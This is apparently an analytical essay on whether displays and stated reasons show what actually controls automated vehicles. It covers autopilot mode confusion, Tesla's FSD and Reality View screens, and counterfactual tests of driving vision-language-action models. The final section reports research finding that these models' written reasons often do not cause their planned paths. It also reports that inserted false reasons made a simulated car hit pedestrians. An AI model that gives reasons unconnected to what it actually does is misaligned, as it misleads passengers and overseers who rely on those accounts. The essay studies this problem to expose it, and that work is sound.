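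The case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew was cleared to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain entered 5,000, which armed the altitude capture, a setting that makes the autopilot stop the climb at the selected altitude. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode, which replaced the capture setting and disarmed it. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, leaving nothing to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

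Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: which of four vertical modes was active, and whether capture was armed. A third variable held the pilot's belief about capture. In the pilot's simple mental model, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot turns capture off. The rule was that the pilot should expect a level-off exactly when the autopilot was armed to capture or already levelling off.

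Murφ, a program developed at Stanford University, found a violation in 0.24 seconds. In the sequence it found, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears its target altitude, and the pilot then selects a climb rate. These were the essential events of the simulator flight, though Rushby had given the program only the rules of the autopilot and the pilot's belief.

Leveson and Palmer had already examined the case by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Rushby made that change and ran the search again. The change removed the original surprise but created a new one, because pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. After he reversed that part of the change, the program found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again during the level-off, capture would be disarmed but the aircraft would level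 off anyway. Rushby made the model ignore the button during that phase. The next search covered all seven remaining states and found no errors.

A repair to one mode can easily disturb another, and this method's main advantage is that a designer can recheck the whole model in a fraction of a second. But finding no faults in the final check vouches only for the model, and Rushby writes that he has "no idea" whether the model accurately represents the real autopilot. The original fault is more credible than the final success because a crew had actually encountered it.

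Rushby also used the model to test a display. To represent a pilot who misremembers the setting, he added an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. As expected, the search found many errors. He then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the repaired autopilot, the pilot's belief was correct after every action, and the search found no errors.

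That result depends on the pilot looking at the light. The simulated MD-88 already had a window that went blank when capture was disarmed, but the captain moved the control a tenth of a second later, too soon for anyone to react. Rushby's model does not include reaction time or divided attention. A display that passes the test contains enough information, but pilots may still miss that information, as they often miss mode changes highlighted by a green box.

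### How far the method reaches

Researchers have applied these methods well beyond aircraft. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews work on medical pumps, cash machines, telephones and cars. In one case, researchers modelled a pump that delivers medicine into a vein. Three messages on its screen were supposed to appear whenever it was delivering medicine, and at no other time. A model checker found that pressing a function key could replace the message while delivery continued. This check directly tests whether the display follows the control state, without requiring a model of the operator.

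The main obstacle is the number of possible states, which can double with each additional yes-or-no variable, so 20 such variables allow about a million combinations and 30 allow about a billion. According to Rushby, programs can routinely examine tens of millions of states one by one, and other techniques can handle far more by representing many states together. Quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, are harder. Bolton and colleagues put the limit at about half a dozen continuous variables for the techniques they reviewed. Designers often avoid the problem by simplifying. Rushby, for example, needed to know only whether the aircraft was near its selected altitude, rather than its exact height.

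If a simplified model differs from the real machine, a search can report problems that do not exist or miss ones that do. The operator's mental model is even less certain, since nobody can read it directly. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's view that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable. Rushby reasonably answers that he is looking for designs that are likely to cause errors, so a plausible model is enough, even if it does not match any particular pilot's. But while a fault found with a plausible model is worth investigating, finding none is only weak evidence that the design will not mislead a pilot who understands the machine differently.

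Bolton and colleagues also found little or no work connecting these proofs to workload, timing or trust. They suggest using formal methods alongside simulations and experiments with people. This seems right, because the two approaches catch different errors. Model checking can cover sequences of button presses that a few dozen pilots in a simulator would never try, but it cannot detect that a label is too small to read.

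### What changes when the controller is learned

All of this assumes a complete formal model of the machine, which nobody has for a neural network that drives a car. The network's next action depends on thousands of continuous numbers, while the methods that Bolton and colleagues reviewed can handle about six. Rounding each number to "high" or "low" would not help much, because a thousand of them would still allow about 10<sup>301</sup> combinations. The rounding could also merge two states in which the car behaves differently, which is the error the test is meant to find.

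Updates add to the difficulty. When Rushby changed one rule of his autopilot, he could edit the model and repeat the search at once. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, including inputs the engineers did not mean to affect. A proof about the old network therefore does not carry over to the new one, and someone would have to build another model before repeating the search.

One possible way around this is to extract a finite model from the trained network. A researcher can record the network's internal activity over many runs, group similar patterns into a manageable number of states and note which state tends to follow which. Another approach ignores the internal activity, feeds the network many sequences of inputs and looks for a small state machine that gives the same outputs. For a simple controller with few inputs and a short memory, the extracted model may be close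 to the original. It may also reveal a mode that nobody designed, which engineers could then compare with the display.

For a car on public roads, such a model would have serious gaps. It would describe the network's behaviour only in the runs that the researcher recorded, which might not include the unusual conditions in which a driver most needs to know what the car will do. Someone would still have to name the model's states, and where behaviour changes gradually, any boundary between two states would be partly arbitrary. A proof that the display was adequate for the extracted model would apply to the car only if someone also showed that the network always behaved as the model did.

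Engineers can still use parts of the method. They can check the displays of a car's designed modes, such as lane keeping, as thoroughly as an autopilot's. They can also look for failures in the learned part without a complete model. If testers find two situations that look the same to the driver, both on the screen and through the windscreen, but the car brakes in only one, that pair is enough to show that the display is inadequate for a driver who has to know when to brake. Finding no such pair is much weaker evidence that the display is adequate, because the testers may have missed one.

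## How the displays of learned driving systems are built

A car's screen can show what controls the car only if engineers connect it to the right part of the driving software. They have four main options. They can draw the list of objects that a planner receives, train one network to produce both a picture and a path, attach a probe to an already trained network, or have a separate model generate a street scene from the driving network's features. Each option allows a different kind of mismatch between the screen and the steering.

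### Drawing the planner's objects

For most of the past decade, carmakers' driving software produced a list of objects and lane lines, and a separate 3D graphics engine on the dashboard computer drew a ready-made model for each item, according to *四大工程秘密*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

Even if the planner and the display receive the same list of detected objects, the screen may not match what the car responds to. The graphics software may hide uncertain detections to keep the picture calm, while the planner slows the car for them. The software may also have no 3D model for an unusual object, such as a fallen ladder. The planner, in turn, may ignore an object on the list. Engineers can check for all of these faults by reading and editing the list.

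### Adding an output or attaching a probe

If a network has no object list to display, engineers can add an output that generates the display and train it alongside the others. *Foundation4D* (Zhou, 2026) describes a network in which one shared body processes video from several cameras and supplies four outputs: detected objects, the geometry of the scene, a map of occupied space, and a 3D reconstruction. Training object detection together with geometry and occupancy raised a detection score by 1.2 points over training detection alone. Training geometry together with detection cut the error in estimating the cameras' positions on the car by 13.4 per cent. Adding an output can therefore affect the others, because training it changes the features they use.

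Foundation4D does not steer a car, but a driving output could share its features in the same way, which might improve the driving. Sharing features would not by itself make the display show what drives the car's actions, because engineers train a detection output by comparing it with the real street, usually in recordings that people or other sensors have labelled. The training rewards the detection output for showing a pedestrian even if the driving output does not take that pedestrian into account.

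Some readable outputs do help to determine the path. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes many paths, predicts scores for each one's safety, comfort and efficiency, and uses the scores to choose between them. A screen could show the chosen path's safety score, which the car had used in making the choice, but that score would not show which pedestrian or parked van had lowered it.

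Engineers can also train a probe on the driving network's features afterwards, without changing the network. The probe has no effect on the driving, so they can add or remove it freely. But the network may never use the information the probe extracts. The probe can also go out of date, because after engineers retrain the network, the numbers that used to indicate a pedestrian may indicate something else, and the old probe will still turn them into a picture.

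### Tesla's screen from 2021 to version 12

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and navigates while the driver supervises. In July 2021, version 9 of its test release added a larger view of the car's surroundings. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "mind of car", and Nedelea (2021), in *Check Out Tesla FSD V9 And Its New 'Mind Of Car' Feature*, reported that it let occupants see what the vehicle "sees". Musk's name implied that the display showed the system's control state, but Tesla's release notes described only an expanded visualization "to show additional surrounding information".

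Tesla's Full Self-Driving display used stock 3D models. According to Cristovao's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, an owners' guide last updated in 2022, the display did not correspond one-to-one with what the car could detect and use, although Tesla kept the two close. Every traffic signal appeared with three lights, regardless of how many it had. A dog model represented any animal of about that size, and a pile of debris represented any object the software could not identify.

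Some of the colours showed the car's plans. The display turned a vehicle blue if it was in the car's intended path or about to enter it, and dark grey if the car was following it as the lead vehicle. These marks were crude, but they showed drivers which objects mattered to the car's next move, information that a realistic picture of a street lacks.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes version 12 of Tesla's driving software, from 2024, as the company's first true end-to-end system, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. 钛媒体 reports that Tesla gradually removed the readable outputs between the cameras and the controls from then on. The screen still showed 3D models, so something must have supplied their positions, but the steering no longer had to depend on those positions.

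### Elluswamy's case for end-to-end driving

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, defended this design in a conference talk, *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026). He mainly argues that readable stages lose information. He calls them "leaky abstractions" because a perception module cannot pass every detail of a scene, or all the uncertainty in its measurements, to the planning module.

One of Elluswamy's examples is a puddle. A programmer can write one rule to avoid puddles and another to stay out of the oncoming lane, but sometimes the car can obey only one of them. Which rule the car should break depends on whether a vehicle is coming and whether the car has a clear enough view to tell. He argues that the car has to weigh the whole scene at once.

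In another example, a Tesla waits while some chickens, including a straggler, cross the road. In a similar clip, a car backs up and drives around geese that are standing still. The two cases differ partly in how the birds move their legs. He jokes that a modular system would need "a chicken leg detector" and then a way of predicting where the chicken is going. In an end-to-end network, such details can influence the controls even if no engineer anticipated them.

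Elluswamy adds that a neural network's computing time is easier to control, which matters when a car has to react in real time, and that the system can improve with more data and computing instead of more hand-written rules. He estimates that Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving data a day, though most of it is too dull to be worth collecting.

He also rejects the idea that nobody can understand such a network. Engineers can attach probes to study whether it has registered its surroundings. They can also train it to write out reasons or reconstruct the geometry of the scene, then check whether these fit the action it took. They can remove most of this when the car is on the road, where there is little time to compute it. He says the 3D reconstruction he showed, which a viewer can move around in, is "part of the same neural network that produces the control action".

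The argument about lost information is a good one, but it works best against modules that exchange bare lists of objects, since modules can also pass on probabilities and much richer data. The argument also counts against displays. A screen that draws a chicken at the roadside leaves out the leg movements that made the car wait, just as a list of objects would. Probes that engineers remove before a drive can help them find faults later, but give the driver no information.

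Elluswamy roughly estimates that 30 seconds of input comes to two billion tokens, or small units of data, from which the network has to produce two actions: a steering angle and an acceleration or braking value. The main difficulty he describes is that a network can easily pick up "spurious correlations", cues that accompany the right action in the training data but are not the reason for it. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) lists two such problems as key challenges in training driving networks. In the copycat problem, a network learns to repeat what the car was just doing, since a car that is braking usually keeps braking. In target point bias, it relies too much on the next point of its planned route and too little on the road.

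A picture of the street is little help in catching such errors. Suppose a car is braking only because it was already braking, and the screen correctly shows a pedestrian ahead. The driver will naturally conclude that the car is braking for the pedestrian, and may expect it to do so next time. Elluswamy argues that training a network to reconstruct the scene also helps it learn the right connections. This is plausible, since Zhou found that training for one output can improve another, but the driver still can't tell which cue the car relied on in a particular case.

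### How Reality View generates a street

Tesla began sending FSD version 15 to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026, with a wider release planned for December (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). Its new display, Tesla Reality View, shows the car and the surrounding street from a virtual camera above the vehicle, with lifelike buildings, trees and headlights. Elon Musk said on X that the picture is AI video generated in real time, without the video-game engine that many people had assumed Tesla was using. *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (DaSilva, 2026) raised the concern that drivers will look at the screen instead of the road.

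Musk described the design in a longer post, summarized in *不靠遊戲引擎 特斯拉車機即時生成路況* (陳, 2026) and *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (新智元, 2026). The cameras feed an encoder that produces a new set of features 18 times a second, which go to two separate models. A driving model with about 3 billion parameters (a network's adjustable constants) turns the features into steering, acceleration and braking. A display decoder with about 1 billion parameters turns them into the picture.

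Elluswamy's statements do not fully match Musk's account. He had earlier put the version 15 network at about 10 billion parameters, according to IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), while Musk's two models add up to 4 billion. The encoder might account for some of the difference, but Tesla has not published its size. 新智元 reports that Elluswamy also said the end-to-end model that drives the car draws the scene. He may have meant the whole network, including the encoder and everything attached to it. If he meant the driving model itself, he and Musk disagree on an important point, because a picture made from that model's later layers would be more closely connected to the car's actions. Musk's account is more detailed, and it puts the fork before the driving model.

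The display decoder is a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise. Many such models need dozens of steps for each image, but Tesla uses a variant called mean flow, which needs only one or a few. To make a new image, the decoder adds some noise to the last one it generated, then removes the noise using the latest features as a guide. This takes less computing than starting from scratch and keeps the video steady from one frame to the next. The decoder runs on half of one of the car's six neural-network accelerators.

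The decoder takes four encoder cycles to produce a block of eight frames, which it delivers all at once. At 18 cycles per second, this takes 222 milliseconds. The eight frames also take 222 milliseconds to play at 36 frames per second, so each block is ready just as the previous one ends. In 222 milliseconds, a car travels 3.1 metres at 50 km/h and 6.8 metres at 110 km/h.

The total delay could be longer. If the eight frames redraw the 222 milliseconds before the decoder started work, each frame reaches the screen 444 milliseconds after the moment it depicts, by which time a car at 50 km/h has moved 6.2 metres. If the decoder extrapolates the scene forward, the picture may look more current, but part of it is a forecast. Musk acknowledged that the delay is rather high and expects to cut it by about 35 per cent by feeding newer features into the decoder partway through its work.

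The driving model can act before the display updates. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a test drive in which the car braked for someone running across a parking lot before the driver, Sawyer Merritt, had spotted the person. If the display lags behind the driving model, a car could start braking before the runner appears on the screen. Even a display perfectly connected to the control state would then show that state as it was a moment earlier. This delay matters when a child runs into the road, though hardly at all for a parked van.

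The decoder also has to invent part of what it shows. The virtual camera looks down on the car from a place where there is no real camera, so the far side of a parked van has to come from what the decoder learned about vans. Musk describes the decoder as a slimmed-down version of a model Tesla uses in its data centres to generate synthetic training video. In his talk, Elluswamy played a scene that a Tesla model of this general kind had recreated from a real drive. The scene included the pedestrian and dog he wanted to test, but a stop sign was missing. Although he reasonably said that the sign was not the important detail for that test, it might be important on a driver's screen.

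Other parts of Reality View are easier to check. A blue arrow over the road shows the planned turn, which a passenger can compare with the turn the car makes. Pins mark parking spaces the car might use, and 新智元 reports that tapping a different pin makes the car change course to that space. But when Merritt tapped another space, nothing happened, and he had to switch to manual driving, select the space and turn FSD back on. When a tap does change the car's course, it shows that the selected pin affects the plan, but passengers have no equivalent way to test the painted street.

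### Why shared features do not mean shared use

陳 concludes from the shared encoder that the picture shows how the driving system understands its surroundings. 钛媒体 writes that the puddles, potholes and obstacles on the screen are ones that the driving model has actually recognized. Neither conclusion follows from the design that Musk described. If *x* is the camera input, *E* the encoder, *h* the features, *P* the driving model and *G* the display decoder, then:

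*h* = *E*(*x*), action = *P*(*h*), display = *G*(*h*)

*P* and *G* receive the same numbers, but they can use different ones. Suppose *h* contains only two numbers. *h*₁ is high when something in the road has moving legs, and *h*₂ is high when something has an upright human outline. The driving model brakes if *h*₁ is above 0.5, and the display decoder draws a person if *h*₂ is above 0.5. The training data contains only empty crossings and people walking.

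| Scene | *h*₁ (moving legs) | *h*₂ (human outline) | Car | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty crossing (in training) | 0.1 | 0.1 | drives on | nobody |
| Person walking (in training) | 0.9 | 0.9 | brakes | person |
| Person gliding across on an electric scooter | 0.1 | 0.9 | drives on | person |
| Person walking behind a mattress they are carrying | 0.9 | 0.1 | brakes | nobody |

In every training scene, what the screen shows matches how the car drives, and both are correct. They don't match for the scooter rider, which is dangerous because the driver sees a person on the screen and assumes that the car will stop.

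More training on the same scenes would not help. Suppose that each model instead computes a weighted average, *wh*₁ + (1 − *w*)*h*₂, and responds if the result is above 0.5. In every training scene *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal, so the average is the same whatever *w* is, and training does not favor any value of *w*. For the scooter rider, the average is 0.9 − 0.8*w*, so a model responds only if its *w* is below 0.5. By chance, one model could end up with a *w* below 0.5 and the other with a *w* above it.

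A real encoder produces thousands of numbers, and Tesla's training data surely includes people on scooters. With more varied data, the two models will agree on more objects. But a driver most needs a reliable display for the rare objects on which they still disagree.

Research on other driving systems shows that a planner can work well without much of the available data. Kirby and colleagues compress the thousands of tokens that an encoder produces for each frame into a small fixed set for each camera, and their system still matches or beats strong competitors. Choromanska (2026) reports in *AD-E2E-JEPA* that a system kept its planning performance with a sixteenth as many image patches, each described by a quarter as many numbers, which is one sixty-fourth of the original data. A display decoder connected to the full data could draw many things that never reached the planner. These systems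 are not Tesla's, and the results don't show which objects are lost, but they make it unsafe to assume that a driving model uses everything it receives.

Striking examples of agreement between the display and the car's behavior also leave open whether the display shows what determines the car's actions. 新智元 describes a night drive in which a large broken branch blocked the lane. Reality View drew the branch, and the car backed up and went around it. Two models that used the features in entirely different ways could have done the same, as long as the branch was clearly represented in the numbers each one used. Tesla credits the new encoder with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical driver interventions, though Nedelea points out that Tesla gives no baseline. Better features could improve the driving and the display separately, without making either depend on the other.

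Changing *h* directly would be more informative. In the two-number example, a tester could take the ordinary walking pedestrian and lower *h*₁ from 0.9 to 0.1. The car would drive on while the person stayed on the screen, revealing the fault even if the tester had not thought of scooters. Erasing the pedestrian from the camera image would not reveal it, because both numbers would fall together. Only someone with access to the car's internal features can test it by changing *h*. Musk and Elluswamy have described how the parts connect, which is a reason to run this test but does not establish its result.

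The shared encoder does have an advantage over two unconnected networks. If glare keeps a pedestrian out of the features, neither the driving model nor the display decoder can detect that person from them. For example, a driving system might miss 100 of every 10,000 pedestrians, 80 because the encoder loses them and 20 because the driving model overlooks them although the features contain them. The screen would probably leave out the 80, which would warn an attentive driver, but it could still show the 20. If a separate network drew the screen, as in the earlier example, 99 of the 100 would appear. How well Tesla's screen warns drivers of missed pedestrians therefore depends on how the system's errors divide between the encoder and the driving model, and an outsider cannot work that out from the screen.

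Even this advantage is incomplete, because both models may have other inputs. Elluswamy lists sound, navigation instructions and the car's speed among the inputs to the driving network. A car that pulls over may be responding to a siren, which the street scene cannot show. The display decoder also starts from its own previous picture, so an object could stay on the screen for a while after it has gone from the features.

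### When an object is missing from the screen

Critics of Tesla's displays usually point to the opposite problem, objects that are on the road but not on the screen. In *If You Pay Attention to Tesla's FSD Map on the Dashboard*, Tangermann recounts a *Rolling Stone* reporter's ride in a Model 3 with the older display. Arthur Maltin, who was driving, pointed out two women the screen showed as one person. He said that cars appeared and disappeared on the screen and that parked cars moved around. Maltin works for a public relations firm that represents the Dawn Project, a group founded by one of Tesla's most outspoken critics, so he had a reason to look for faults, but anyone in the car could have checked what he pointed out.

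These are accuracy errors, since the screen did not match the street, but they do not show what the car was using to drive. The planner may have had the same wrong count of pedestrians, or it may have had both women while the display left one out, and the screen would look the same in either case. Maltin also had to take over several times during the ride, once when the car almost hit a recycling bin. Connecting that near miss with the display would require knowing whether the bin was on the screen at the time and whether the driving software had detected it.

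Teslas have clearly responded to things that their screens did not show. Cristovao reports that cars slowed for speed bumps through several software versions before the bumps appeared on the screen. In 2022 the software could also detect emergency vehicles, but the screen did not yet mark them as such. A driver who took the display as a full account of what the car had registered would have underestimated how much it detected. That mistake is less dangerous than trusting a car to stop for someone it has overlooked, but it can still lead the driver to brake or swerve unnecessarily.

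Flickering objects are annoying, but they can alert a driver that the software's detection may be uncertain. The planner may be using steadier data, but the flicker is still a reason to pay attention. Reality View could remove this clue. Each picture starts from the one before, so the decoder can carry a doubtful object smoothly from frame to frame, and the driver would see a solid car even if the detection was weak.

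## Whether a driving model follows the reasons it states

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) takes in camera images, describes the road and its decisions in text, and outputs a path for the car. It might write "Slow down for the pedestrian on the crosswalk". This sentence gives the pedestrian as the cause of the braking, while a picture of the pedestrian would show a passenger only that someone is there.

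The chipmaker NVIDIA develops a family of these models called Alpamayo. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the first version discussed here, lists safety checks during driving as a possible benefit of written reasoning. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the model works. A language model receives the images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short reason word by word. It stores internal numbers for each part of the input and each word it writes. A second network, the action expert, reads these numbers as it refines random noise into a path.

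The reason may not cause the path, even though it comes first, which makes it look like the cause. The action expert can also read the numbers for the images and the car's motion, and nothing in the design forces it to use the numbers for the reason.

Developers usually score a driving model's stated reasons against reference answers and its planned path against what a human driver did in the same scene. Both can be right even if the reasons don't affect the path, so a tester has to change the stated reasons and see what happens to the path.

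### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. AutoVLA writes its path as a series of action codes directly after its text. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, then passes a numerical summary, rather than the text itself, to its planner. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share the design described above. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 version they tested had learned only from examples, while 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones.

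The researchers used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 driving events from another, PhysicalAI-AV. They ran AutoVLA on both, ORION on DriveLM, and the two Alpamayo models on PhysicalAI-AV. In each scene they kept the images and other inputs fixed, replaced the model's reason with an edited one, and had the model plan again. There were five edits, illustrated here with an invented reason, "Stop for the pedestrian on the crosswalk":

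| Edit | What it does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | removes the text | nothing |
| Filler | substitutes meaningless characters of the same length | ". . . . . ." |
| Mistake | has a language model rewrite the decision | "Speed up because the crosswalk is empty" |
| Negate | reverses the decision with a fixed template | "The path is clear, so there is no need to stop" |
| Swap | inserts a decision from another scene | "Nudge left to pass the parked van" |

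A path is a list of points that the car should reach at set times. To compare two paths, the researchers measured the distance between each pair of matching points. The average of these distances is the average displacement error (ADE), and the distance between the last pair is the final displacement error (FDE). If the paths are 1, 2 and 6 metres apart at three successive points, the ADE is 3 metres and the FDE is 6 metres. Both paths here come from the same model, so a large value means only that the edit had a large effect. It doesn't mean bad driving, as it does when developers use these measures in the normal way, to compare a planned path with a human driver's.

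A model might also react to a change in wording that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each reason, and measured how far the paraphrase moved the path. For an edit *T* in scene *s*, the paired effect is:

Δ<sub>*T*</sub>(*s*) = *D*(*a*<sub>*T*</sub>, *a*<sub>self</sub>) − *D*(*a*<sub>paraphrase</sub>, *a*<sub>self</sub>)

*D* is the ADE or FDE, *a*<sub>self</sub> is the path planned from the model's own reason, and the other two are the paths planned from the edited and paraphrased reasons. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the paired effect is 0.7 metres.

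For comparison, the researchers also blanked out the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The Mistake edit had an average paired effect of 0.639 metres on Alpamayo-1.5, and blanking the cameras moved its path by 3.28 metres. Dividing the first by the second gives 19.5 per cent. The same calculation for every model and edit, using the ADE, gives the following percentages:

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
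|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

AutoVLA and ORION's paths depended on some text being present, but much less on its meaning. Manalu and colleagues found that the two models' paths moved by an average of 15.65 per cent when the reason was deleted or replaced with filler, and by 3.26 per cent when its meaning was changed. AutoVLA was more sensitive to meaning than the second average suggests, as its path moved by 8 to 10 per cent under the Mistake edit. ORION's path moved no further when the researchers rewrote the decision than when they paraphrased it.

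Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes of meaning moved its path, by up to 19.46 per cent in the researchers' figures, but deleting the reason moved it hardly any further than paraphrasing did. The model can apparently plan much the same path without a reason, though a contradictory reason can change that path. So even for this model, the reason shown on a passenger's screen may have contributed little to the path it accompanies.

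### How much is a fifth of the camera effect?

Manalu and colleagues conclude that stated reasons are only weakly coupled to actions. That conclusion depends partly on their using blanked cameras as the comparison, which is an extreme intervention. Blanking the cameras removes the pedestrian along with the road, the lane markings and all other traffic, and leaves the model with an input it has probably never had to drive with. Editing one sentence of the stated reasons could hardly have as large an effect, even if the model always acted on them.

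The distances are more informative. The Mistake edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path an average of 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. A better comparison would be a change to the image with the same meaning as the edit. For example, a researcher could erase a pedestrian from the image, separately erase the pedestrian from the stated reason, and compare how far each change moved the path.

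Displacement also doesn't measure whether the plan changed in the direction the reason implies, so a model that brakes when its reason is to speed up would score as well as one that speeds up. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked the direction in *VLADriveBench* by replacing reasons in a driving simulator. On an empty road, a made-up reason about a pedestrian shortened the distance that Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When they kept inserting a reason about a car ahead, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same way, but three to five times more weakly.

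ORION failed this test. The text affected its planned path, but not through the meaning of the words. One of ORION's own reasons for braking shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres, and the same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect. The word "depicts", repeated many times, shortened the distance by 0.85 metres.

Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles on the simulated road while inserting statements that the road was clear into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, but it stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. When the stated reason and the image conflict, the outcome seems to depend on how easy the obstacle is to see. The simulator looks different from the real footage on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo, which probably weakened the model's use of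 the images, so the researchers treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

One experiment suggests the opposite. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) took a real scene in which a car accelerates through a green light and gave Alpamayo-1.5 five conflicting reasons, including an emergency stop and turns in both directions. The planned paths were nearly identical, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion. They call the reasoning "ornamental". But they tested only this scene, while Manalu and colleagues found effects on average over hundreds. That average could combine many scenes in which the reason does nothing with fewer in which it has a large effect. This would not explain why the planned paths barely changed even with the images hidden, so the two results remain hard to reconcile.

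### Left, right and a bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited reasons matched their paths. They took every scene in which a model stated that it would go left or right and looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
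| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA does far better here, although the meaning of its text had less influence on its path than in Alpamayo-1.5. The driving instruction that AutoVLA receives along with the images could explain this, because an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left.

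Alpamayo-1.5's result is no better than chance, but the test may underrate it. Its reasons often concern a "nudge", a small sideways movement within or around a lane, while a path's endpoint also depends on the shape of the road. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 89 metres in the 6.4 seconds that an Alpamayo path lasts. Over that distance, even a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre shifts the endpoint sideways by about four metres. If the road bends right, a car that moves a metre to the left within its lane still ends up about three metres to the right.

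Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, found a case in which a car's path matched the model's stated decision but appeared to contradict it. Alpamayo-1.5 gave "nudge left" as its decision because a trash bin was sticking out into the lane. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but the lane itself curved right. Relative to the lane, the car moved left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

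Yu and colleagues judged 150 of the model's reasons by hand, with the road layout available. They set aside 50 that misdescribed the scene, proposed something unsafe or made no sense. The path matched the reason in 74 of the other 100. This figure covers stopping and following as well as moving sideways, and the researchers chose scenes for variety, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46 per cent. But it suggests that much of the apparent contradiction comes from the endpoint test. The edited-reason experiments don't have this flaw, because they compare two paths along the same road.

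### Removing the object that the reason mentions

If a model's reason for slowing down is a parked truck, removing the truck should change both the reason and the path. Manalu and colleagues tested this by marking the object named in each reason in every camera view and frame, then using an image-editing model to erase it along with its shadows and reflections. After discarding edits that left visible traces, they had 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

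The models then wrote new reasons and planned new paths. None of the new reasons described the erased object as still present, which shows that the text depends on what is in the images. But the new path did not always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had originally stated the decision "nudge right", citing a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it stated "nudge left", citing another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

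The researchers give examples of this mismatch but no rate, and a sideways nudge is hard to judge by eye. Even when the text and the path both change, they may have responded separately to the edit, since both depend on the same camera image. *What Do They See?* (2026) traced erased objects through the internal layers of an Alpamayo model. In some cases, the erasure barely changed the activity at the last token before the action expert took over from the language model, but changed the path considerably. The action expert must have picked up the difference elsewhere in the stored numbers.

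### Does training make the reason matter?

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, had already studied the question by changing how a model was trained. They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples, each with a written explanation of what the human driver did, and trained versions of the same model with different information left out. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plans. Both scores below are for a three-second horizon, and higher is better.

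| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasons, has all inputs | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Writes no reasons, has all inputs | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Writes no reasons, has no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Writes reasons, has images but no text about its motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Learning to write reasons did not improve the driving, and the version without images scored as well as the rest. The driving got much worse only when the model lost the text inputs, which gave the car's current and past motion and its destination. Song and colleagues therefore propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis: current training methods teach models to plan from shortcuts like these text inputs, and the written reasoning is a by-product that does not produce the plan.

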